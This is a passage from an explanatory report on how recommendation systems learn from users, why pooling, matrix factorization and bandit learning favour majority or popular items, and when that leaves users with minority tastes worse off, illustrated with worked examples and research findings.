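# Recommendation systems that learn from their users: why they favour the majority's choice and when that leads individuals to worse decisions

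## How a recommendation system learns from its users

A recommendation system is software that ranks or selects options for a person. Shops use one to suggest products beneath the item a customer is viewing, streaming services to lay out the home screen, and social networks to order posts. Two long-standing methods are content filtering and collaborative filtering. Content filtering uses descriptions of the items. If someone tags a song as slow and acoustic, for example, the software offers it to people whose profiles carry the same tags. Collaborative filtering needs no descriptions and predicts what a person will like from other people's choices or ratings. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, say it works in any domain and is generally more accurate than content filtering. It handles new items and new users poorly because there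 is no record of them yet.

This reliance on other people also causes concern, because a system that learns from its users as a group may steer someone with unusual tastes toward whatever suits everyone else. Critics often treat three separate claims as one: that choices become more alike, that some individuals end up with worse options, and that users as a whole are worse off. Each claim needs its own evidence. If a system helps ninety people out of a hundred find something better and leaves ten with something worse, the second claim is true and the third is probably false.

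### One suggestion, followed through the cycle

Take an invented streaming service with three viewers and three shows. The table gives the number of times each viewer has watched each show.

| | Talent show | Crime drama | Nature series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Suppose the service ranks shows by total viewings and leaves out anything the viewer has already seen. Cleo, who has watched only the nature series, sees the talent show first (5 viewings) and the crime drama second (2). She watches the talent show, perhaps because it appeals to her and perhaps because it was first. The service writes a 1 into the empty cell in her row. Overnight it recomputes the totals, and the talent show now has 6 viewings against 5 for the nature series. The next morning a fourth viewer, Dev, signs up and sees the talent show first.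 A day earlier the two shows were tied, and Dev would have seen them in random order. The service recommended the talent show to Cleo and then counted her viewing as more evidence that people like it.

Recommendations influence what users choose, and those choices become training data for the next recommendations. This cycle is a feedback loop. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the distortions in such data, divides the loop into three stages: collecting data from users, learning a model from the data, and serving the model's results back to users.

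Large services run the same cycle but log far more detail. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates an entire Netflix homepage, row by row. Each training example holds the information the service had about the user, the page it showed, and what the user did with that page, such as playing a title, giving it a thumbs-up or abandoning it. A reward formula scores each reaction. A series binged in one night scores higher than a film watched for ten minutes, and an abandoned title gets a negative score. Between large training runs, the engineers update the model every day on the latest day's data mixed with a sample of older data. In an online test, the new model raised Netflix's main engagement measure by 0.24%, which Wang and colleagues rank among the largest gains from an algorithm in recent years. They also warn that once the model supplies the live pages,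 repeatedly training it on pages from its own earlier versions may make it degenerate. They train it on rewards, and not just on past pages, partly to counter this.

*TAGR* (2026) describes an advertising model for live streams at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose service has more than 400 million daily users. The model trains continually on requests and reactions as they arrive.

### Scoring: user numbers times item numbers

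Ranking by total viewings is the crudest method available, and it gives everyone the same list. The personalised methods look quite different from it and from each other, but Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, showed that the usual ones share a common form. The system holds a list of numbers for the user and a list of the same length for the item. It multiplies the lists position by position and adds up the results:

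score(user, item) = u₁ × i₁ + u₂ × i₂ + u₃ × i₃ + …

It then sorts the items by score and shows the highest. The methods differ in where the scores come from. Here is what each would do with Cleo on the first day, before she has seen either the talent show or the crime drama.

| Method | Cleo's numbers | Talent show's numbers | Crime drama's numbers | Talent show's score | Crime drama's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
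| Overall popularity | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Similar users | 0, 0.67 | 4, 1 | 0, 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Similar items | 3 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.66 |
| Matrix factorization, two numbers each | 1.41, 2.45 | 0.85, −0.52 | 0.24, 0.25 | −0.08 | 0.95 |
| Matrix factorization, one number each | 1.41 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 1.20 | 0.34 |

(The scores come from unrounded numbers. Only the order within a row matters, since the methods use different scales.)

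**Overall popularity.** Every user has the single number 1 and every item has its total of viewings, so Cleo's tastes play no part.

**Similar users.** Cleo's numbers are her similarities to Ana and to Ben, and a show's numbers are Ana's and Ben's viewings of it. One common measure of similarity, the cosine, multiplies two people's rows position by position, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cleo and Ben overlap only on the nature series, so their similarity is (2 × 3) / (3 × 3), or 0.67. Cleo and Ana have no shows in common, so their similarity is 0. Only Ben's viewing therefore affects Cleo's scores, and the crime drama moves to the top.

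There is a theoretical reason why so many early systems took a weighted sum of other people's ratings. Pennock, Horvitz and Giles (2000), in *Social Choice Theory and Recommender Systems*, used results from the mathematics of voting to prove that a weighted sum is the only rule that meets a few mild-looking conditions. One condition is that if every other user rates one title above another, the prediction must rank them the same way. If the ranking must also stay the same when each person's rating scale stretches by a different factor, the only rule left is to copy one other user's ratings.

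**Similar items.** Here Cleo's numbers are her own viewings, and a show's numbers are its similarities to the shows she has watched. Only the nature series counts in her case. (The table uses the plain sum; many versions divide by the total similarity.) The similarity again comes from other people's behaviour, not the shows' content: the crime drama resembles the nature series because Ben watched both. Hu, Koren and Volinsky note in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* that this variant handles large datasets better and is often more accurate. It is also easier to explain to customers, because they know the items but not the similar users.

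**Matrix factorization.** This method gives each user and each item a short list of numbers and finds them by fitting. The computer looks for the lists whose products come closest to the entries already in the table, which means making

Σ (actual entry − score)² + λ × (sum of all the squared list numbers)

as small as possible. The second term, with its adjustable weight λ, penalises large numbers so that the model does not simply memorise its data. The toy fit above leaves the penalty out and treats all nine cells as known. Real systems typically use 20 to 100 numbers per list. Nobody decides beforehand what the numbers stand for, though some turn out to be readable. When Koren and colleagues factorized the Netflix ratings, the first number separated lowbrow comedies and horror films from more serious films with strong female leads, and the second separated quirky independent films from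 mainstream formula.

The last two rows of the table differ only in the length of the lists. With two numbers in each list, the fit can reflect Cleo's taste, and the crime drama ranks first. Cutting each list to one number puts the talent show back on top. This is a small case of popularity bias, a system's tendency to recommend popular items more often than users' own tastes warrant, and it occurs here in a method meant to be personal.

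Many versions also include a separate term for how highly an item is rated in general. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 stars more than the average film, and a critical viewer called Joe rates films 0.3 stars lower than most people do. Before accounting for Joe's particular taste, the system estimates that he would give *Titanic* 3.9 stars.

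Current systems build on this arithmetic. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the two-tower model as the standard design. One neural network turns everything known about the user into a list of numbers, another does the same for the item, and the score is typically still the product of the two lists. A larger model then ranks the highest-scoring items. The code that the social network X (2026) has published for its main feed works this way. It retrieves posts by multiplying the lists, and a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) then predicts the probability that the user will like, reply to, repost, mute or report each one. The final score is a weighted sum of those probabilities, with negative weights on muting and reporting. *Beyond Co-purchase Relation* (2026) reports that the Polish marketplace Allegro also still uses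 plain popularity, recommending category bestsellers when its learned models don't provide enough recommendations.

### What a logged choice shows

The numbers in the table could have been star ratings, which are explicit feedback because the user states an opinion. Viewings, clicks, purchases and listening time are implicit feedback, behaviour that the system treats as a sign of preference. Most platforms have far more implicit feedback and rely mainly on it.

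Implicit feedback is easy to misread. Hu and colleagues, who built a television recommender from viewing records alone, point out that the viewer may be asleep, that a purchase may be a gift, and that someone who never watched a show may dislike it or may never have heard of it. They therefore split each entry into an assumed preference, which is 1 for any viewing and 0 for none, and a confidence weight, 1 + 40 × viewings, which determines how closely the model is fitted to that preference. Cleo's three viewings of the nature series get a weight of 121. Her empty cell for the crime drama gets a weight of 1, so it counts as weak evidence that she isn't interested. Netflix's engineers deal with missing viewings by drawing random titles as negative examples, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge amounts to a mild prior in favour of popular titles.

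Ratings avoid some of this, but people choose which items to rate. Chen and colleagues cite a survey that asked users about randomly selected items and compared the answers with the ratings users give voluntarily. People mostly rate things they like, and are more likely to rate something very good or very bad. Seeing other people's ratings also affects the ratings they give.

A deeper difficulty is that people choose from what they are shown. Chaney and colleagues modelled this in a simulation. Each item has some value to the user, who can judge only part of it before trying the item. The user picks the item with the highest known value after multiplying by a position factor, which is n^−0.8 for the item in place n. They chose that exponent to approximate observed click rates. The factor is 1 for first place and about 0.57 for second, so a user picks the second item over the first only if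 it looks at least 1.74 times as good. An item in tenth place has to look more than six times as good as the first.

If real users behave roughly like this, a log entry records the user's choice among the options shown, which depends on their positions and what the user knew. Cleo's best option might have been far down the list or missing from it. *DUET* (2025), another Kuaishou system, learns from clicks and watch time on the items users saw, and adds items they did not see to reduce the resulting error. But no user has reacted to those added items, so any label on them must be an estimate.

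### What "a worse decision" can mean

Judging whether Cleo lost anything requires a measure that is not in the log. That measure is utility, which is how good an option is for a particular person, whether or not that person or the system knows it. The individual best option is the available option with the highest utility for that person. The typical option is the one that most users choose, or the one that scores best when users are averaged. These two can differ, for instance when six people slightly prefer one show and four strongly prefer another. For a great many people, the typical option is also the individual best option, which is why choosing the typical option often works. The two differ for a minority user, meaning someone whose tastes differ from those of most users of the same system, whatever social group that person belongs to.

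"A worse decision" then has at least three meanings, and they are not equally easy to measure.

The strictest definition of a worse decision is choosing a dominated option, one that is worse than another available option in at least one respect and better in none. An example is paying more for the identical hotel room on the same terms. An observer can detect this knowing only that people prefer to pay less, so it is clear evidence. But the definition is too narrow for most of what recommendation systems handle, such as films, none of which dominates another.

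A broader meaning is getting less utility than another available option would have given. If the crime drama were worth 7 to Cleo and the talent show 3, she would lose 4 by watching the talent show. This meaning matters most here, but the loss is hard to observe because nobody sees what the other option would have given her. Simulations assign the utilities themselves, which makes the loss exact but leaves open whether real people resemble the simulated ones. Laboratory experiments can attach a cash payment to each option. *Algorithm Overdependence* used a related method in five experiments, which gave consumers inferior recommendations and found that they followed them anyway. In the field, researchers can randomise who gets recommendations and compare the results, but they still need a stand-in for utility. Wan, Kumar and Li (2023) ran such an experiment in *How do recommendations help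 consumer search products* and measured a product's value and fit to taste using affinity scores from a collaborative filtering algorithm. Their measures therefore depend partly on the kind of system being judged. Engagement, the measure Netflix reported, is an even looser stand-in.

Researchers can also measure regret, which is wishing one had not chosen something, by asking people directly or counting returns and cancellations. But regret depends on what a person finds out afterwards. If Cleo never hears of the crime drama, she won't regret missing it, however much she would have enjoyed it. Someone can also regret a sensible purchase because it happened to break.

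Homogenization occurs when users' choices become more alike than their tastes are. With some benchmark for tastes, it is easier to track in a log than any of these losses, but it does not by itself establish a loss. Claims about users as a whole raise a further problem because they require adding up gains and losses across people. Pennock and colleagues note that economists usually hold that one person's utility scale is not comparable with another's. Researchers who report average utility have therefore assumed a common scale, such as money or a five-point rating, and their conclusion depends on which scale they chose.

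Things can go wrong at four steps between Cleo's taste and the show she ends up watching. The first is pooling, because even if everyone has chosen well, adding up their choices points to what most of them prefer. The second is modelling, where a personalised method can still favour popular items, as the one-number factorization did. The third is the human response, because people are influenced by what is at the top of the list and what others have chosen, sometimes even when their own information is better. The fourth is retraining, when the system learns from choices that its earlier lists influenced.

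## Why pooled choices point to the majority's option

Pooling means adding up many people's choices or ratings, and it comes before any personalisation. Suppose ten people use a service that offers two options, A and B. Seven of them get a utility of 0.6 from A and 0.5 from B. The other three get 0.1 from A and 0.9 from B. Everyone knows their own taste and picks the option they prefer, so A gets seven choices and B gets three. A system that ranks options by these counts will recommend A to everyone.

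| | Each of the seven | Each of the three | Average over all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Everyone gets B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Everyone gets their own best option | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 |

If the service can offer only one option, B seems better. When everyone moves from A to B, seven people lose 0.1 each and three people gain 0.8 each. The count doesn't reflect this difference because each choice adds one, however strongly the person prefers the option. Nobody in the example chose badly, so the loss comes entirely from adding up their choices.

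The size of the loss depends on how strongly the minority prefers B. If the three had got 0.5 from A and 0.6 from B, recommending A to everyone would give an average of 0.57, recommending B to everyone would give 0.53, and recommending each person's own best option would give 0.60. The most-chosen option would then also be the better single option, and each minority user would lose only 0.1. The log would be the same in both cases, with seven choices for A and three for B.

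### How far the most-chosen option can fall short

Researchers who study voting measure this loss by a voting rule's distortion, which is the largest possible ratio of the best option's total utility to that of the option the rule selects. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) traces the measure to a 2006 paper by Procaccia and Rosenschein. In the example above, the ratio is 0.62 / 0.45, or about 1.4. The ratio would be close to 3 if 51 people out of 100 got 0.5 from either option and happened to pick A, while the other 49 got nothing from A and 1 from B. A would win the count with a total utility of 25.5, against 74.5 for B.

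If each person's utilities sum to 1, the distortion of choosing the most popular option grows with the square of the number of options. With ten options, for example, the winner may have only a tenth of the votes, and each of those voters may get a utility of only 0.1 from it. The total utility could then be about a hundredth of the maximum. *Beyond the worst case* (2023) cautions that such results describe the most unfavourable set of preferences, however rarely it occurs. They show that relying on choice counts can lead to a large loss, but not how often it does.

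*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) calculates the same measure for utilities found by multiplying a user's list of numbers by an item's list. If all the numbers are non-negative and each list sums to 1, the worst case grows in proportion to the length of the lists times the number of users or items, whichever is smaller. The paper is mainly about pooling human ratings to train chatbots.

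Counting choices can also fail the majority when near-duplicates split the votes of like-minded people. Suppose eight viewers want a crime drama and each watches a different one of eight almost identical crime dramas, while two other viewers watch the same nature series. The nature series comes first with two viewings, against one for each crime drama, even if the other eight viewers have no interest in it.

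### Averages and compromises

Ratings carry some information about strength of preference. If the ten users had rated A and B honestly on a common scale, B would have had the higher average. But averaging is also biased, because it can favour an item that is nobody's first choice. For example, there might be three groups of equal size. Each group rates its own favourite 5 and the other two groups' favourites 1, and everyone rates a fourth item 3.5. Each favourite averages (5 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 2.33, so the fourth item wins with 3.5. It would score zero in a count of choices, because nobody picks it while their favourite is available.

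If a service can show only one item, the fourth is a sensible choice. It has the highest total, and showing it avoids giving two thirds of the users an item they rate 1. But every user rates it 1.5 points below their favourite.

Some researchers object to judging the outcome by totals. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) describes two children who both like the front seat of a car best, then the back right, then the back left. One child always gets the back right, and the other alternates between the front and the back left. This may count as fair when measured by utility, even though only one child ever sits in front.

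Caiata and colleagues propose giving each of N people control over 1/N of the system's choices, to use only for their own favourites. In the three-group example, each group's favourite would then appear a third of the time and the fourth item would never appear, which lowers the average from 3.5 to 2.33. In the ten-person example, A would appear 70% of the time and B 30%, for an average of 0.50. That is higher than the average from always choosing A, but not higher than the average from always choosing B. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses to give everyone an equal say, but someone who cares only about how much people enjoy what they get would not.

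Showing several items at once eases the conflict between the two groups if the order takes both into account. *Ranking with Diverse Intents and Correlated Contents* (2013) gives an example in which any of nine documents would satisfy 100 users, and only a tenth document would satisfy another 50. Ranking by popularity puts the tenth document last, so the 50 must get past nine results that are useless to them. If users favour the top of a list as strongly as in the click model described earlier, many of the 50 might never reach it. Moving the tenth document to second place helps them and doesn't hurt the 100, because the first result already satisfies the larger group.

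### Why no pooling rule avoids every problem

Counting ignores strength of preference, and averaging needs a common scale. Pennock and colleagues showed that a better rule is hard to find. They treated collaborative filtering as an election in which the other users vote on the titles that one user has not yet rated. Besides following unanimous rankings and ignoring differences between people's rating scales, the rule had to meet two further conditions:

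- **Universal domain.** The rule works for any table of ratings and makes a prediction for every title that somebody has rated.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The predicted order of two unseen titles depends on other people's ratings of those two titles and on how similar those people are to the user, judged from titles the user has already rated. Other people's opinions of *Waterworld*, which the user has not rated, should not affect whether the system places *Ishtar* above *The Apartment*.

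Rating scales matter because some people use only the top of a ten-point scale, and some critics give only a thumbs up or down. When there are three or more unseen titles, a system can meet all four conditions only by copying one other user. The proof adapts the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that only a dictatorship meets similar conditions in elections. The system can choose a different "dictator" to copy for each user, based on similar taste. If the dictator has not rated some titles, the system copies a second one for those.

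Relaxing the condition on scales allows the weighted sum. People may still start their scales at different points, but a two-point gap must mean the same for everyone. Pennock and colleagues also derive the weighted sum in another way, adapted from the economist John Harsanyi. This derivation treats ratings as utilities and requires that if every other user rates two titles equally, the predicted ratings for those titles are also equal. It allows negative weights, so a high rating from someone with opposite tastes can lower a film's predicted rating.

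Counting first choices meets the scale condition because only each person's top pick matters. It fails the independence condition, which is why near-copies of a crime drama could make the nature series win. Averaging meets the independence condition but assumes that one person's points are worth the same as another's. The earlier conclusion that B was better than A for the ten users relied on the same assumption. If each of the seven cared three and a half times as much as their points indicate, A would be the better single option.

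The theorems restrict the form of the rule but don't determine the weights. When a newcomer has no ratings, the system has no basis for giving one person more weight than another. With equal weights, the weighted sum becomes a plain average, so every newcomer gets the same list. Pennock and colleagues concede that designers of commercial systems typically care more about accurate predictions than about the theorems' conditions.

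### A system that learns by showing one list

In the examples so far, everyone's preferences were on record before the system picked. A live service has to learn by showing items, and it gets reactions only to those it shows. The usual model for this is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who must discover which slot machine pays best by playing them. One standard method is the upper confidence bound, or UCB. It scores each item as

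average result so far + V × √(2 ln t / N)

where V is the highest possible result, t is the number of rounds so far and N is the number of times the item has appeared. The second term is a bonus for exploration. It is large for items with few showings and shrinks as they accumulate. In each round the system shows whichever item scores highest.

Patterson's Georgia Tech research poster, *Recommendation Systems with Unfairness and Feedback Loops*, applies this to a majority and a minority who click or pass on a single item. The probability of showing the majority's preferred item tends to 1, and that of showing the minority's tends to 0. The gap in accumulated utility between the two groups grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and UCB's exploration does not prevent this.

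The poster gives only an informal statement. Ling and Ziani (2026), also from Georgia Tech, prove a related and more general theorem in *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups*. In their model, users arrive one at a time, drawn independently from a population that does not change. Each round, the system shows a fixed number of items and receives the user's valuations of only those items. It may use everything it has learned from past users but nothing about the current one. They call such a policy group-blind. They also assume that a single set of items is best for the population on average, and that at least one group would do better with a different set.

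Under these assumptions, total regret grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds. Regret is the accumulated shortfall compared with giving every user the items best suited to them. Because the system has no information about the next user, the expected value of any set it shows is that set's average over the population, which cannot exceed the best set's average. If fully tailored recommendations would average more than the best set, the system loses at least the difference in every round, however much it has learned.

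In the worked case, two thirds of users belong to the majority and one third to the minority. The system shows each user one item, which has a value of 1 to them if it is their own group's item and 0 if it is the other group's. If the system can't tell the groups apart, its best choice is to show everyone the majority's item, for an average value of 2/3. Tailored recommendations would average 1. Users therefore lose an average of 1/3 each, or about 1,000 units over 3,000 users, and the whole loss falls on the minority.

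Exploration does not help because the system already has enough information about averages. Under the UCB formula, it shows the minority's item roughly 200 times in 200,000 rounds, which is enough to estimate the item's average well and correctly find that it is lower. Minority users make nearly 67,000 visits and receive about a third of those 200 showings.

The theorem concerns averages, though, and the majority's favourite does not always have the highest average. If a UCB system could observe the true utilities of the ten users in the first example, it would settle on B, the minority's favourite. The seven would bear the loss, which averages 0.07 per visit over all users. The system converges on the majority's item only if the two groups care roughly equally, or if the feedback hides the difference, as yes-or-no clicks often do.

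In one simulation, Ling and Ziani used the real membership patterns of eight book clubs on Goodreads, with 15 books and valuations generated from a model of genre tastes. Regret under group-blind UCB rose at a constant rate over 200,000 rounds. They acknowledge that tastes may differ less in real catalogues than in their theoretical examples. The ban on using any information about the current user fits a bestseller list or a visitor's first page, but not a system with a long record of each person's viewing.

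The result can differ when the population changes over time. *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* (2018) studies the case where satisfied users attract more people who share their tastes. If another item succeeds early, its fans keep arriving and the best item's fans may never arrive in large numbers, so UCB may fail even to find the best item. The paper proves that, with positive probability, UCB never earns a reward from the best item.

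The majority's data can also help a minority, since the system may learn something from it that is useful to both. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) compares a learner trained only on minority users with one trained on everybody. Either can serve the minority better, depending on the problem, and the paper proves that no algorithm can come close to the better of the two in every case.

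### When the system knows a little about each user

The majority keeps an advantage even when the system has some information about the individual and aims only to please users. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, models a system that receives one noisy signal of each user's type and then recommends one of two items. Users get a payoff of 1 from their own type's item and 0 from the other. If the signal is pure noise, the system does best by showing everyone the majority's item.

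Suppose 30% of users are in the minority, and a better signal averages 0 for them and 1 for the majority, with the same bell-shaped error in both groups.

| Standard deviation of the error | Minority users who get their item | Majority users who get theirs | Minority item's share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 92% | 27% |
| 1 | 36% | 91% | 17% |

The system assigns a higher initial probability to a user belonging to the majority, so it needs fairly strong evidence before it recommends the minority's item to anyone. As the error grows, the minority suffers most of the resulting harm. Haupt proves that when the errors are symmetric between the two types, the minority item's share of recommendations never exceeds the minority's share of users.

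Asymmetric errors can reverse this. Suppose there are 100 users, and a signal flags all 30 minority users along with 30 of the 70 majority users. A flagged user is equally likely to be of either type, so showing the minority's item to all 60 is as good as any other policy. The minority's item then gets 60% of recommendations, which is twice the minority's share of users and the highest figure possible in Haupt's model. The only users shown the wrong item are the 30 flagged majority users. Whether real systems measure minority tastes less accurately than majority tastes is therefore an empirical question.

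### Why the majority is often right

The strongest argument for following the crowd applies to questions with a correct answer. Suppose people judge independently which of two phone chargers will last longer, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority in a group of three is then right about 65% of the time, in a group of eleven about 75%, and in a group of 101 about 98%. The French mathematician Condorcet published this result, known as the jury theorem, in 1785. In a larger group, the share of people who are right is more likely to be close to 60%, and so more than half. If each person has only a 40% chance of being right, larger groups do worse, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

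People who never talk to each other may still not choose independently, because they may have read the same misleading review, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out. Suppose the available information is sound in 80% of cases and misleading in the other 20%. If each person has a 70% chance of being right when it is sound and a 20% chance when it is misleading, each is right 60% of the time overall. The majority of even an enormous crowd is right only about 80% of the time, because most of its members are wrong when the information is misleading. *Jury Theorems* rejects as untenable the idea that huge groups become infallible, but defends the claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable. People who copy earlier choosers weaken independence further, by starting what economists call information cascades.

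The theorem also applies only when the correct answer doesn't depend on how people vote, as with how long a charger lasts. The seven users who preferred A and the three who preferred B were not disagreeing about a fact, so no majority could show that the three were wrong.

Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017) found that crowds can be useful for matters of taste too. Their paper, *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, used ratings from Jester, a website that asked people to score jokes from −10 to +10. Most rating data have large gaps, but over 14,000 Jester users had rated all 100 jokes. The researchers randomly divided 14,000 of these users into communities of 250. They set aside 25 jokes as a test and treated each person as having heard between 5 and 75 of the others. They then used several strategies to predict which joke in each of the 300 possible test pairs the person would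 find funnier. They repeated the whole procedure 2,000 times.

The simplest strategy averaged the ratings of everyone in the community. Another, the similar crowd, included only people whose ratings correlated positively with the person's own. A third weighted everyone's ratings by their similarity to the person's own, and a fourth, the clique, averaged the ratings of the ten most similar people. Copying a single random person got about 54% of pairs right, a little better than a coin flip, so people shared a sense of humour only slightly.

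Averaging the opinions of the whole crowd or the similar crowd worked best for people who had heard few jokes. These broad averages were the best strategy for more than four fifths of people at the lowest level of experience, but for only about 10% at 75 jokes. Similarity weighting overtook the whole crowd after about 15 jokes and the similar crowd after about 20. The clique also overtook the whole crowd after about 15 jokes, but took about 35 to overtake the similar crowd. Copying the single most similar person was almost never the best strategy.

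Two people who agree on five jokes may have done so by chance, so someone who seems to share your taste can be a poor guide to what you will like. Averaging everyone's opinions ignores differences in taste, but it avoids this error because it doesn't require estimating whose tastes are similar. The same trade-off applies to recommendation systems, since several of these strategies are the same as early collaborative filtering algorithms.

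Individual results varied widely around these averages. After 25 jokes, the whole crowd predicted more than 70% of pairs correctly for people with the most mainstream tastes, but it did worse than chance for people whose ratings, on average, correlated negatively with other people's. The clique was the best strategy for people with unusual tastes, even when they had heard few jokes. Some people with mainstream tastes matched everyone else about equally well, and they never did better by looking for similar others.

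Analytis and colleagues found the same pattern in communities of 25 and in a single pool of all 14,000 people, so it does not depend on having a small circle of friends. But jokes are only one domain, and people willing to rate 100 of them may not be typical. The scoring also counts every wrongly predicted pair equally, whether the person slightly preferred one joke or loved it and hated the other. The results therefore show how often the crowd misleads someone with unusual tastes, but not how much enjoyment that person loses.

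## Why personalised recommendations still favour popular items

Matrix factorization gives each user a separate ranking instead of a single pooled list, but it can still favour popular items because it captures what most users have in common before what sets one user apart. The earlier fit reflected Cleo's taste only when it had two numbers per list. With one number, it put the talent show first.

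### Popularity as the strongest pattern

*How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the score matrix, a table of predicted scores with a row for every user and a column for every item. Singular value decomposition splits this table into layers, each with one number per user, one number per item and an overall strength called its singular value. Multiplying a user's number, an item's number and the layer's strength gives that layer's contribution to the user's score for the item. Adding up all the layers restores the table. The strongest layer is called the main layer, and its list of item numbers is called the main direction.

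All users share the same item numbers within a layer, so the main layer ranks the items identically for everyone who has a positive number in it. Rankings become personal only when other layers are added. In the earlier fits for Cleo, the one-number version kept only the main layer of the viewing table, and the two-number version also kept the next strongest layer.

| | Talent show | Crime drama | Nature series |
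|---|---|---|---|
| Total viewings | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Main direction | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Cleo's score from the main layer | 1.20 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Adjustment from the next layer | −1.28 | 0.61 | 2.00 |
| Cleo's score from both | −0.08 | 0.95 | 2.66 |

The main direction resembles the total viewings, with a cosine of 0.96. Three shows are too few to prove much, because a list that gave all three equal weight would reach 0.94. In a large catalogue, an equal-weight list is unlikely to match the totals so closely. If the tenth most popular of 3,000 items had a tenth of the top item's viewings, the hundredth had a hundredth, and so on, the equal-weight list would reach only 0.12.

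Lin and colleagues measured this cosine for three models on three datasets: film ratings from MovieLens, reviews from the Chinese site Douban, and news reading on the Brazilian site Globo. One model was plain matrix factorisation, and the other two were neural networks that pass information along the links between users and items. They also varied the formula each model minimises in training. The cosine exceeded 0.98 in every combination.

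The main direction resembles ordinary popularity because both are counts of viewings, but the main direction gives some users more weight than others instead of weighting everyone equally. Each user's weight is their number in the main layer, which is larger for people who watch a lot and who watch what other heavy viewers watch. In the toy table, Ana's viewings weigh 2.4 times as much as Cleo's.

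Lin and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the cosine. They assume that the model has enough capacity to fit its data and that popularity follows a power law, meaning that the item in place g has viewings proportional to g^−α. A larger α means a steeper drop from the hits to the rest. The general bound is

cosine ≥ σ₁² / (r × √ζ(2α)) × √(1 − r × (ζ(α) − 1) / σ₁²)

where σ₁ is the strength of the main layer, r is the number of interactions with the most popular item, and ζ(α) is the sum 1 + 1/2^α + 1/3^α + … For α above 2 it simplifies to

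cosine ≥ √((2 − ζ(α)) / ζ(2α))

which is about 0.89 at α = 3 and approaches 1 as α grows.

Interactions in real catalogues are spread much more evenly than that. With α above 2, the top item would have more than 60% of all interactions, whereas the most popular film in the MovieLens data has about 0.5%. The general bound doesn't apply to MovieLens either, because it requires σ₁² to exceed the number of interactions with all the other items combined. σ₁² is about 560,000, and the training data contain nearly 700,000 interactions. So the theorem covers extreme cases, and the evidence for ordinary catalogues is the measured cosines.

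### How training enlarges the pattern

A model amplifies the popularity in its data, rather than just reproducing it, when it loses the weaker layers. This can happen in two ways.

Some recommendation systems give each user and item a short list of numbers. A model with 32 numbers per list can represent at most 32 separate patterns in users' choices, and the best fit keeps the strongest ones. Engineers choose short lists to save memory and stop the model from memorising noise. When Lin and colleagues shortened the lists on MovieLens, the strongest pattern's share of the total squared strength rose, and so did the proportion of popular items in the recommendations.

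The other is to stop training early. Most models learn by gradient descent, which starts from small random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. Under idealised conditions, with very small steps, a layer whose final strength is s has the following strength at time t:

σ(t) = s × e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/σ(0))

Layers with a higher final strength grow sooner. If two layers both start at 0.01 and their final strengths are 10 and 1, the stronger layer reaches half its final strength at time 0.35, when the weaker is at about 2% of its own. The weaker layer gets halfway at time 2.3. In the MovieLens experiment, recommendations were most skewed toward popular items early in training and became less so later, but many weak layers were still far from their final strength when training ended. Training for much longer takes more computing time and risks overfitting.

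A second theorem links the strength of the main layer to the lists people see. It assumes the power law again, and a main direction that matches popularity almost perfectly. Then the most popular item takes first place for at least every user whose number in the main layer exceeds

√(2ζ(2α)) / (1 − 2^−α) × (σ₂ + σ₃ + …) / σ₁

As the main layer grows relative to the others, this threshold falls and more users pass it. The theorem shows the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size. The squares of the users' numbers sum to 1, so a typical number among the roughly 6,000 MovieLens users is 0.013. At α = 2, the guarantee covers a typical user only if the remaining layers add up to less than 1% of the main layer.

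The measured effect is still large. In the Douban data, the most popular 20% of items account for 86.3% of the interactions but fill 99.7% of the recommendation slots under matrix factorization. The top 0.6% of items fill more than 63% of the slots.

Not all of that rise is an error. Suppose a listener gives 70% of plays to 20 hits and spreads the other 30% evenly over 300 obscure tracks. Each hit has a 3.5% chance of being the next play, and each obscure track has a 0.1% chance. A system that predicted these chances perfectly and recommended the ten most likely tracks would recommend ten hits. Comparing popular items' share of interactions with their share of slots therefore doesn't show how much of the rise comes from the lost layers and how much comes from filling a short list with the most likely items.

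### Shrinking the popularity layer

A better test is to weaken the main layer and see whether predictions improve. Lin and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the training formula equal to σ₁² times an adjustable weight. Because the main direction is so close to popularity, they could estimate σ₁ from the column totals of the predicted scores instead of computing it directly. On MovieLens, this lengthened a training pass from 0.177 to 0.181 seconds, compared with 649 seconds for the direct calculation.

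The accuracy measure was NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit when the items a user chose are near the top of the list. The ordinary test used a random portion of the logged choices, while a "debiased" test sampled them so that popular and obscure items appeared equally often.

| | Ordinary test, plain | Ordinary test, with penalty | Debiased test, plain | Debiased test, with penalty |
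|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.3572 | 0.3857 | 0.1490 | 0.1745 |
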